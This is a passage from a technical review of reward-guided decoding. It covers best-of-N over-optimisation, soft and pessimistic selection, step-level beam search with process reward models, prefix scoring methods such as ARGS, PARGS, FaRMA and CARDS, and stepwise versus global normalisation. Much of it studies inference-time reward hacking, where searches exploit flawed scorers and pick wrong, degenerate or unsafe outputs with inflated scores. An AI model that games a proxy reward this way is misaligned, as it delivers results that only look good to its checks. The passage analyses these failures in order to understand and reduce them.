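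Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-N chose among up to 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score across all pool sizes grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range. Collecting more comparisons is therefore an expensive way to make deeper search useful.

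Their theory explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. To show that the predicted gains are achievable, they use an ideal proxy whose score equals the expected true reward given the training comparisons. A search cannot over-optimise such a proxy, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if the proxy's highest scores are wrong, as those of real proxies sometimes are.

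Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They present a theorem that expected true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates $N$ grows. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Expected quality is then 0.49 with 1 candidate, 0.92 with 7, 0.06 with 500 and 0.63 with 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

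As a remedy, they study *soft best-of-N*, which draws the winner at random from the pool with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of candidate $i$. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice ignores the scores, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a pool of 100 includes one flawed response with a score of 1. Ordinary best-of-N returns the flawed response every time. With $\lambda = 10$, soft selection returns it only about 9% of the time.

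With these numbers, soft selection from 100 candidates returns responses that score about 0.90 on average, and about 0.9% of them have the rare flaw from the earlier example. Ordinary best-of-10 gives nearly the same results, 0.91 and 1.0%, with a tenth as many samples. Soft selection therefore works much like using a smaller pool. It is useful when the pool already exists or when finer control is worth the extra sampling, but it does not identify which high scores are false.

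The experimental results fit this account. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a second test, with proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, soft selection reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline after it. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, ignoring its scores worked best. Finding the right $\lambda$ requires a set of responses with known true quality, at least for an initial calibration.

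Another option is to add the base model's log-probability to the reward, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes as a form of regularised best-of-N. This discourages improbable responses, but it can bring back the faults of scoring by likelihood.

### Unfamiliar responses and pessimistic selection

Reward models learn from a limited set of responses, so they may be least reliable on unusual ones, which larger pools are more likely to contain. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong response to each mathematics problem usually had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. As the pool grew, the reward models switched more often from a correct answer to a wrong one. The finding about rare answers would be stronger with a baseline, because on problems with many different wrong answers, even a random wrong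 response would usually have a rare answer.

Adding up the scores of all responses with the same final answer should help, since a rare answer then needs more than one mistakenly high score to be chosen. With one outcome reward model, this raised accuracy on MATH from 65% to 67% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 47% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a process reward model, it changed accuracy by at most one point.

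*Pessimistic selection* lowers a response's score when the scorer is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unreliability from how unusual a response looks to the reward model:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the base model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one.
3. For a new response, measure the network's prediction error, which should be larger for unusual text.
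4. Subtract the error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward, and return the response with the highest result.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. The small network learned only from GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at 512:

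| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, but little of it on MATH-500. Unlike soft selection, the penalty can improve on the best result of ordinary best-of-N, because it adds information that the score does not contain.

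On the two harder sets, though, choosing the most typical response without using the reward worked best. The penalty may therefore help partly by favouring typical answers in the required format, not only by detecting inflated rewards. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long, wrong solution that was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A penalty for unusual text would not catch a mistake that the base model makes often, such as the wrong numbers in translations that COMET failed to detect.

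### Searches that select at every step

A search that selects during generation uses the scorer many times, and each use could introduce a harmful error. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. It compared beam search over solution steps, guided by a process reward model (PRM), with best-of-N at equal budgets of up to 256 solutions. The experiments used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 500 competition mathematics problems.

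Beam search clearly outperformed best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. That alone doesn't show that beam search got worse, since best-of-N may have improved faster. But on the easier questions, beam search did become less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N showed no such decline. On questions of medium difficulty, beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest questions neither method made much progress.

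This pattern makes sense if the search sometimes finds rare text with an inflated score. Replacing the base model's typical answer with an unusual one is riskier on easy questions, where the typical answer is already right, than on harder ones, where it is wrong. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern without step-by-step search, with best-of-32 doing worse than majority voting on easy questions and better on hard ones.

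Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. These resemble the degenerate outputs of translation search, although here a learned verifier gave them high scores. Snell and colleagues think exploitation of the PRM is the likely cause. They also tested a search that looked up to three steps ahead before scoring, and it generally did worst at a given budget. They attribute this to both exploitation and the extra computation needed to look ahead, but the experiment does not separate the two.

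In a more recent test, on robot control, the experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with the scorer. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of robot movements. A simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best score for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator's predictions, either by adding noise to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

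Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But results on some tasks got much worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on one group of tasks involving human safety fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When the task was to hand over a soda can, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and the soda result comes from ten attempts per setting.

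The clearest evidence of the mechanism comes from individual decisions. With noisy object positions, the selection rule allowed only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most progress. The number of actually unsafe decisions rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety filter could not remove these actions, because the simulator had predicted they would be safe.

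Soft selection from 75 candidates raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was only 1.3 points. The best setting depended on the type of error, so a user would need to know something about the scorer's faults to choose it. The 53.0% and 52.2% results are slightly above the 49.8% achieved with an accurate simulator and ordinary selection, so some of the improvement may come from chance or from faults in the scoring rule itself.

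### Searches that kept improving

More search against an imperfect scorer often keeps helping over the range researchers test. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, and a separate, larger model to grade the selected answers. With best-of-N, the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40, and the selected answers beat the single answer in all 32 settings.

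Beam search guided by the judges also improved with every increase in budget, from 4 continuations per step to 20, but it did not always beat a single answer written without any search. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the single answer scored 55.1, while beam search rose from 40.5 to 51.0 with one judge and from 45.7 to 54.8 with the other. Judging unfinished answers seems to have lowered scores here, and a larger budget recovered only part of the loss.

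These results are evidence against a general rule that more search lowers quality. Quality could still fall with larger searches, since a flaw found in one answer per thousand would appear in only 4% of pools of 40. The beam search judge and the final grader also saw the same list of criteria for a good answer to each question. Most users have no such list, and sharing it makes the judge and the grader more likely to agree.

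None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026 to write the candidates. Zhang and colleagues used base models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Yu, Wu and Block tested one with 3 billion. A stronger base model should produce fewer wrong answers, but a reward model may score the remaining ones higher. The safe pool size could grow or shrink, depending on which effect is larger. Measuring this would require scoring large pools from current models against known correct answers.

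## Scoring unfinished text

Any search that chooses text before a response is complete needs a score for prefixes. A translation model provides one, because its probability for a prefix is the total probability of all complete outputs that begin with it. In the *merci beaucoup* tree, "Many" has a probability of 0.25, the sum of 0.24 for "Many thanks" and 0.01 for "Many cheers". This score can mislead a search, as it does when greedy decoding starts with "Thanks", but it has a definite meaning, and the model is trained to predict every token of each training translation.

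An outcome reward model is trained to score complete responses, using annotators' comparisons between them. It can also score half a sentence, but the training objective doesn't determine what that score should be or how it should relate to the score of the complete response.

### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem: a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses may give a prefix any value at all. Their proof writes the reward of a prefix as a sum of token rewards:

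$$r(x, y_{1:t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} r(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})$$

Preference data constrain the sum of token rewards only for complete responses. A response of 100 tokens has 100 token rewards, but only their total affects the loss, so countless ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well.

One way to divide the reward among tokens is to put all of it on the last token and zero on the others. Every unfinished prefix then scores zero, so token-level guidance adds zero to every candidate's log-probability and the decoder makes the same choices as the base model. The reward affects only the choice of the last token, when almost all of the text is already fixed.

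Other divisions steer the search somewhere else. The table shows three reward models applied to the first word of the *merci beaucoup* tree, with a reward weight of 1:

| Rewards for "Thanks", "Much", "Many" | Rewards plus log-probabilities | First word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.72, −0.95, −0.59 | Many |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.92, −1.05, −1.39 | Thanks |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.82, −0.25, −1.19 | Much |

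For every two-word phrase, all three models could give the same reward. They would then have the same training loss, and no test on complete phrases could distinguish them.

### How trained reward models score prefixes

The theorem describes only what the loss permits, and a trained reward model's prefix scores should be less arbitrary than that. The model processes prefixes and complete responses with the same weights, and it usually starts as a language model that already represents a good deal about how a text is likely to continue. Training sets also contain short responses, so the first two sentences of a long response may look like a complete short one. Experiments are needed to determine how much less arbitrary these factors make the scores.

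The results for *ARGS*, which uses an outcome reward model at every token, are mixed. When Rashid and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts, the summaries averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model, against −0.11 for ordinary sampling. Some of this gain may come from greedy decoding, since *ARGS* takes the top token at each step and the baseline drew tokens at random. Their English–German translation test used a greedy baseline and a reward model trained to prefer corrected translations to the originals. Greedy decoding scored 31.7 BLEU and *ARGS* 29.4. With reported error margins of about 3.5 points, this is only weak evidence that the guidance made the translations worse.

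They also tested prefix scores directly. Two people looked at 40 pairs of summaries, some cut short, and chose the more promising one in each. An outcome reward model agreed with them on 50% of pairs cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half, 50% at three-quarters and 80% for complete summaries. Each figure comes from at most ten pairs, so the differences between the three cut lengths aren't meaningful. Across all the cut summaries, though, the model's agreement with the two people seems close to chance.

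Xie and colleagues ran a larger test on HH-RLHF. They cut both responses in each pair at the same length and counted how often an outcome reward model gave the higher score to the prefix of the preferred response. The model did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. They compare these figures with an ideal of 100%, which no scorer could reach, because if two replies open with the same five words, those words can't show which reply will turn out better.

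In their other, more informative comparison, they used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for human judges and asked which prefix was better as it stood. Reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every prefix length. But the judges' preferences between prefixes matched the ranking of the complete responses in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens, and fewer than 65% at 50. So outcome reward models seem to score how good the text looks so far, which is often a poor guide to how good the complete response will be.

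### What a prefix score could mean

Developers can train a scorer on prefixes instead, but then they have to decide what the score should mean. Suppose a search has two openings to choose from. Opening A begins an ambitious answer. The base model finishes it well with probability $p$, for a reward of 6, and otherwise badly, for a reward of −6. Opening B begins a safe answer that always earns 4. There are at least three sensible ways to compare them:

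- *Expected score*: the average reward when the base model finishes the response. This is $12p - 6$ for A and 4 for B.
- *Best reachable score*: the reward of the best possible completion. This is 6 for A and 4 for B.
- *Chance of being preferred*: the probability that an annotator prefers a response that starts with A to one that starts with B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is about $0.88p$.

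| Chance that A goes well | Expected score, A against B | Best reachable score, A against B | Chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 against 4: choose B | 6 against 4: choose A | 44%: choose B |
| 60% | 1.2 against 4: choose B | 6 against 4: choose A | 53%: choose A |
| 90% | 4.8 against 4: choose A | 6 against 4: choose A | 79%: choose A |

The rewards and the 50% case come from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to argue against the expected score. Mudgal and colleagues train this score as the value function for controlled decoding.

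PARGS, which Rashid and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem, trains a model to score prefixes by how likely their responses are to be preferred. It cuts both responses in a training pair at the same length, labels the prefix of the preferred response as preferred, and applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response with the first prefix beats one with the second. This probability depends on which responses are in the preference data. If a prefix leads to the best response in one training comparison and to losing responses in two others, PARGS learns that it wins only a third of the time.

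FaRMA, the method in the 2025 paper, trains the best reachable score. The score of a prefix should equal the score of its best one-token extension:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \max_{v} V(x, [y_{1:t}, v])$$

FaRMA's training alternates between two losses. The Bradley–Terry loss sets the scores of complete responses, and a squared-error loss moves each prefix's score towards that of its highest-scoring extension. Repeated updates with the second loss pass the score of the best ending back to the start of the text. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, which makes finding the maximum practical during training and speeds up decoding. FaRMA needed about 53 reward-model calls per summary, while *ARGS* needed 597.

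Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix score should not depend on the base model, because guidance is meant to improve that model. But the base model still proposes the rest of the response, so what it tends to write matters. If guidance stopped after this choice, the expected score would be exactly the right criterion. The best reachable score is the right criterion for a search that will find the best ending, however improbable. Taken literally, it may hardly distinguish one opening from another, because even a bad opening can lead to an excellent response. For example, a wrong step in a proof can always be followed by a retraction and a correct proof.

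Their experiments compared scorers of each kind. A separate outcome reward model graded 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies for each method:

| Method | What the prefix score means | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | – | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| ARGS | Nothing definite | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Controlled decoding | Expected score | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| PARGS | Chance of being preferred | 1.56 | 1.63 |
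| FaRMA | Best reachable score | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so FaRMA's lead is clear on summaries but not on dialogue. Surprisingly, the expected score did worse than a score with no definite meaning. But the methods also differ in training data and network design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how the score is defined.

Prefix scores can be unreliable even when the scorer was trained on prefixes. In Rashid and colleagues' tests of PARGS on summaries, raising the number of candidate tokens per step from 10 to 15 cut the average reward from 3.88 to 2.07 at a weight of 1.5, with similar drops at weights of 1 and 2. The base model assigns the extra candidates lower probabilities, and the prefix scorer presumably overrated some of them. PARGS still improved on *ARGS* in several tests. It reached 33.2 BLEU on translation, and in 20 human comparisons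 on general instructions it won 9, tied 10 and lost 1. On dialogue, its advantage in reward was not statistically significant.

Xie and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, *score consistency*. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They present a theorem that a scorer with this property leads a step-by-step search to the best response. The two openings show why this requirement is too strong. A must score at least as high as B because A's good ending beats B, and B must score at least as high as A because B beats A's bad ending, so the two must tie. The search may then pick B and never reach the best response, so the theorem needs the added assumption that ties break toward the best response.

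The paper's method, SP-PRM, is less strict in practice. It trains on cut pairs much as PARGS does, but it first discards pairs where a reference reward model scores the losing response's prefix higher. This removes some misleading labels, such as those for losing responses that began well and went wrong later. SP-PRM also gives more weight to pairs where the reference model's scores differ widely.

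### Segment-level guidance in CARDS

Scoring less often is an alternative to training a new scorer. A token-level search has to score text that stops in the middle of a phrase or even a word. If the base model and the reward model divide text into tokens differently, adding one token for the first may not add one for the second, and Li and colleagues saw *ARGS* produce worse responses in that situation. Their own method, CARDS, keeps the outcome reward model but tries to consult it only where a unit of meaning has ended. To find these places, it measures the base model's uncertainty before each token as the entropy

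$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

A segment ends before any token at which the entropy reaches a set limit. For LLaMA-7B the limit was 3.0, the entropy of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. It also ends if it reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. Under the acceptance rule described earlier, a segment whose reward $r$ is below the target $\tau$ is then accepted with probability $\exp((r-\tau)/\beta)$.

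The target rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to earn higher rewards:

$$\tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}\,(r^\star - r_0), \qquad r_0 = (1-\alpha)\, r(x) + \alpha\, r^\star$$

Here $r^\star$ is the reward wanted for the finished response, $r(x)$ is the reward model's score for the prompt alone, and $n$ is the response length. With LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used $r^\star = 8.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.7$ and at most 128 tokens. If the prompt alone scores 4.5, the target starts at 6.5 and rises to 7.0 at token 32 and 8.0 at token 96. A segment that brings the reward to 6.3 has a 37% chance of being kept at token 32, but only 9% at token 96.

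CARDS keeps the first segment that scores well enough, so a segment far above the target score has no advantage over one just above it. A rare segment with a hugely inflated score is therefore less dangerous in CARDS than in a search that samples many segments and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The method depends on an outcome reward model being reliable at these boundaries. Li and colleagues compared ways of cutting responses into prefixes on HH-RLHF. They found that with cuts at high-entropy points, the model's accuracy on prefixes came closest to its accuracy on complete responses, and prefix rewards tracked final rewards most closely. They conclude that the reward of such a prefix approximates its value function, the expected final reward.

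A strong correlation doesn't establish that much. Prefix rewards could track final rewards well and still be too low throughout, which is one reason CARDS needs a moving target. There is also a gap in the derivation. To sample responses in proportion to $P(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, the exact score for a prefix is

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \mid \text{the base model continues from } y_{1:t}\big]$$

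This quantity lies between the expected score and the best reachable score. For opening A with an even chance of going well, it is 5.5 at $\beta = 0.7$ and 1.7 at $\beta = 10$, while for B it is 4 at both. CARDS replaces this quantity with the expected score, then replaces the expected score with the outcome reward. At the small $\beta$ that Li and colleagues used, the first replacement alone would reverse the choice between A and B.

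### Where to cut the text

Other ways of finding natural boundaries may work better than entropy. Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The average reward rose from 12.17 to 13.44, and GPT-4's rating out of 10 rose from 7.66 to 7.80. However, the search needed 55% more base-model calls, so the improvement may come from the extra sampling rather than better boundaries.

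Natural boundaries are inefficient for a system that serves many users. A processor generates responses in batches, and if their segments end at different times, the whole batch has to wait for the longest one before the reward model can run. CARDS can instead end all segments together when the batch's average entropy is high, but then many cuts fall in the wrong place. As the batch grew from one response to four, the average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74. GPT-4's rating fell only from 7.66 to 7.48, so badly placed cuts seem to lower the reward more than the quality a reader would perceive.

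Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, avoid the wait by scoring after every 15 or 30 tokens, wherever that falls. They also object to entropy rules because a language model can be confident and wrong. A model that invents a citation may write several sentences of false detail without becoming uncertain, so an entropy rule would not interrupt it. The length cap in CARDS limits this problem, but the cap is also a fixed boundary.

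The measured results favour natural boundaries slightly. GPT-4o compared each method's responses with unguided ones on 300 HH-RLHF prompts:

| Base model | Natural boundaries (CARDS) | Fixed blocks (STARS) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 64.5% wins or ties | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8% | 64.5% |

Each percentage has a standard error of almost 3 points, so either gap could be chance, though both are in the same direction. In a second test with batches of 64, Quamar and colleagues found win rates of 51.5% for CARDS and 51.2% for 15-token blocks, with the fixed blocks producing text about 50% faster. They take this as evidence that fixed blocks match the quality of natural ones. But unguided sampling counts as 50%, so neither method improved on it by much, and their tie is weak evidence about whether the choice of block boundaries affects quality.

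### How long a segment should be

A longer segment gives the scorer more of the response to judge. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by splitting 128-token responses into four equal blocks. On 50 prompts, the reward so far correlated with the final reward at 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. They call their scorer a process reward model, but for dialogue they used a general reward model fine-tuned on human preferences.

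The second figure is unsurprising, since three-quarters of the response was already written. The first matters more to a search. If rewards are normally distributed and the correlation of 0.51 holds among candidates for the same prompt, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 first blocks raises the expected final reward by $0.51 \times 1.87 = 0.95$ standard deviations, about half the gain from a perfectly predictive score. If the calculation mixed responses to different prompts, the correlation among candidates for the same prompt could be lower, because some prompts earn low rewards whatever the response.

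Candidates also differ most in the first block, where the score is least predictive. The variance of their rewards fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. A weak score can still be useful when the candidates are very different. AdaSearch, the method in this paper, can sample 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates for the four blocks, or the same numbers in reverse order. On HH-RLHF, schedules that favoured the early blocks beat those that favoured the late ones for seven of eight base models, by about 4 to 6 points in win rate.

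The right block length depends on the task. For grade-school mathematics, Quamar and colleagues doubled it to 64 tokens because 32-token blocks often split reasoning steps. Mathematical solutions also have natural boundaries between steps. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) ended each step at a blank line, sampled several candidates for the next step and kept the highest-scoring one.

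They also compared two kinds of process scorer in this search, which is a beam search of width 1. On the MATH dataset, the base model alone answered 68.5% of problems correctly. Using a process reward model to choose the steps raised accuracy to 76.3%. Using a value model, whose training target added a discounted reward for reaching the right final answer, raised it to 79.9%. The boundaries and the base model were the same, so the extra 3.6 points came from the scorer. This fits the view that a search works better when steps are scored on where they lead as well as on whether they are correct.

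The labelling rule also implicitly determines what such a scorer's output means. Suppose three of eight completions sampled from a step reach the right answer. The Math-Shepherd rule labels the step correct because at least one completion succeeds. The majority rule that Shen and colleagues use for subjective qualities such as engagement would label it incorrect, and an average would give it 0.375. The Math-Shepherd rule is closer to estimating the best reachable score, while the average estimates the expected score.

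### Whether segments remove the error

If an outcome reward model were already accurate at segment boundaries, retraining it on prefixes should not improve a segment-level search. Xie and colleagues tried this by replacing the outcome reward model in several search methods with SP-PRM. GPT-4 compared the results on HH-RLHF with the base model's own responses. The figures are percentages of wins or ties, before and after the replacement:

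| Search | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level (ARGS) | 56.3 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 55.3 |
| Segment-level (CARDS) | 62.3 → 66.3 | 65.7 → 67.3 |
| Beam search over chunks of text | 68.0 → 74.3 | 66.0 → 70.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0 → 67.0 | 67.3 → 71.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7 → 77.7 | 70.3 → 75.0 |

SP-PRM improved both segment-level searches with both base models, which suggests that errors remained at the segment boundaries. But best-of-64, which never scores a prefix, gained about as much as the chunk-level beam search, so SP-PRM may just be better at scoring responses in general. The token-level search scores the most prefixes, so it would probably have gained more than best-of-64 if prefix scoring was the main fault, but it gained less with both base models.

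Even without this experiment, there is reason to expect some error at segment boundaries. A complete sentence resembles the reward model's training data more than half a sentence does, and choosing eight segments gives small errors fewer chances to accumulate than choosing 128 separate tokens. But a complete sentence is not a complete response. The reward model can score a polite, fluent opening that commits the language model to a wrong answer above a dull restatement of the question that leads to a right one. Longer segments make such mistakes rarer but don't eliminate them unless the segment is the whole response.

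## Choosing piece by piece or among complete responses

A search that scores only complete responses needs no prefix scores, but it can't abandon a bad opening early. Defining a goal that both methods could reach makes it easier to compare this search with choosing piece by piece. One standard goal is a probability distribution that favours high-reward responses while staying close to the base model.

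### One normaliser or one for every prefix

Leaving the prompt out of the notation, give each complete response $y$ the weight $\omega(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The *global target* multiplies the base model's probability by this weight and divides by a single constant:

$$P^\star(y) = \frac{P(y)\,\omega(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} P(y')\,\omega(y')$$

A smaller $\beta$ favours high rewards more strongly. The *normaliser* $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It sums over every possible complete response, so nobody can compute it directly. Developers who fine-tune a language model on a reward usually aim for this distribution. Soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ approaches this distribution as the pool grows.

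A stepwise decoder reweights one token at a time, using a *guide* $G$ that scores prefixes:

$$P_G(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\,G(y_{1:t})}{Z_G(y_{1:t-1})}, \qquad Z_G(y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{1:t-1})\,G([y_{1:t-1}, v])$$

This normaliser is easy to compute because it sums only over the next token, but it has a different value at every prefix. Suppose the guide gives complete responses their true weight. Multiplying the steps together then gives the probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens:

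$$P_G(y) = \frac{P(y)\,\omega(y)}{Z_G(\varnothing)} \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{G(y_{1:t})}{Z_G(y_{1:t})}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prefix. The product on the right is the difference from the global target. Each factor divides a prefix's score by the average score of its one-token extensions, so a response gains probability wherever the guide rates a prefix above what follows it.

The factors all equal 1 if every prefix scores exactly the average of its extensions. Working backwards from the last token, this makes the guide equal to the expected weight:

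$$\Omega(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\omega(y) \mid \text{the base model continues from } y_{1:t}\,\big]$$

With this guide, stepwise sampling matches the global target exactly. Any other guide that achieves this differs from $\Omega$ only by a factor shared by all extensions of a prefix, and the normaliser removes that factor. There is no reason to expect an outcome reward model applied to prefixes, as in *ARGS*, to meet this condition.

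Training the reward model on prefixes does not guarantee that the next token is chosen according to a single distribution over complete responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that their own method, PARGS, chooses each token with probability proportional to a ratio of two different distributions, one over prefixes of length $t$ and one over prefixes of length $t-1$. With a single distribution over complete responses, the numerator and denominator would both come from that distribution. They accept the mismatch because the exact calculation is intractable.

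### The same issue in translation models

Ordinary translation models also normalise probabilities one token at a time. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, argue that, as a result, training doesn't make the comparison that matters, which is between complete responses. They studied chat replies, using the kind of network that translation systems used at the time.

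Suppose the right reply is long and a wrong reply has one token. Training compares the two only at the first token, and does little to widen the gap once the right token is ahead. The decoder compares complete replies, and the right one loses probability at every later token. The right reply can therefore start with the more probable token and still have the lower total probability.

In an artificial test, the most likely right sequence had a true probability of 0.54 and the wrong one 0.40. Without a penalty on large parameters, a model normalised token by token and a model with one normaliser for all sequences learned the same margin between the two. With a moderate penalty, the token-by-token model could no longer separate the right sequence from the wrong one when the right sequence was longer than two tokens.

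Reward-guided decoding has a similar weakness. Once a stepwise decoder has generated a poor prefix, the normaliser divides all of the probability among that prefix's continuations, even if they are all bad. The global target would give those continuations less total probability.

The two problems are similar but have different causes. For a translation model, the chain rule is exact, so normalising each token is not an error in itself. Sountsov and Sarawagi's problem comes from training with limited data and parameters. In reward-guided decoding, the mismatch can arise even with a perfect base model and a perfect final reward, because the guide is inexact. The remedies also differ. Sountsov and Sarawagi's globally normalised model chose from a fixed list of approved replies, so it could score them all. Open-ended text has no such list, so best-of-N has to use a random sample.

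### Two openings

With exact expected weights, stepwise sampling is correct, but keeping only the best-scoring prefix is still unsafe. Suppose the base model starts its responses with A or B equally often. A response that starts with A has weight 10 one time in ten and weight 1 otherwise. A response that starts with B always has weight 2.

| | A, rare ending | A, usual ending | B |
|---|---|---|---|
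| Weight | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability under the base model | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Probability under the global target | 26% | 23% | 51% |

The expected weight is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ for A and 2 for B, so a greedy decoder always takes B and never finds the best response. Best-of-20 finds it with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. The greedy decoder's failure is one of capacity, since the prefix scores are exact and a beam of width 2 would have kept both openings.

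Stepwise sampling avoids the failure by choosing each option in proportion to its expected weight, so it chooses A 49% of the time. It returns the weight-10 response in 26% of attempts. At least one of four attempts therefore returns it 69% of the time, slightly more often than 20 complete samples from the base model do. This comparison assumes a perfect guide, which nobody has for real text.

Widening the beam is not always a practical fix. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues construct a case where the width needed grows exponentially with the length of the string. For example, at length 20, the base model writes random strings of zeros and ones. A string that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all zeros, and 0 otherwise.

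Halfway through, the exact expected reward is 1/512 for every prefix that starts with 1 and 1/1,024 for every prefix that starts with 0. The 512 ten-digit prefixes that start with 1 fill any beam of width 512 or less, so the search returns a string with a reward of 1/512. Sampling digit by digit, in proportion to expected reward, gets the full reward a third of the time. Best-of-N also does badly, because only one random string in 2,048 gets the full reward.

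This case is evidence only against searching for the maximum while using an average as the guide. If the guide were the best reachable score instead, beam search would find the full reward at any beam width. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search beats sampling in some other cases.

### How small errors in the guide add up

A trained guide is only approximately right, and in stepwise sampling its errors can accumulate as the text gets longer. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to sample evenly from the strings that contain no c. The guide is exact except that its scores for prefixes ending in an a are too high, for example by 10%.

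The decoder then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The error can be measured by the largest gap between the probabilities that the decoder and the target give to any set of outputs. This gap is about 2 percentage points for one letter, 19 for 100 letters and 55 for 1,000, although no prefix score is wrong by more than 10%. The error matters when the mix of outputs is important, or when the choices the decoder favours lead to worse final scores. It would not matter to someone who needs only one valid string, because every string is still free of *c*.

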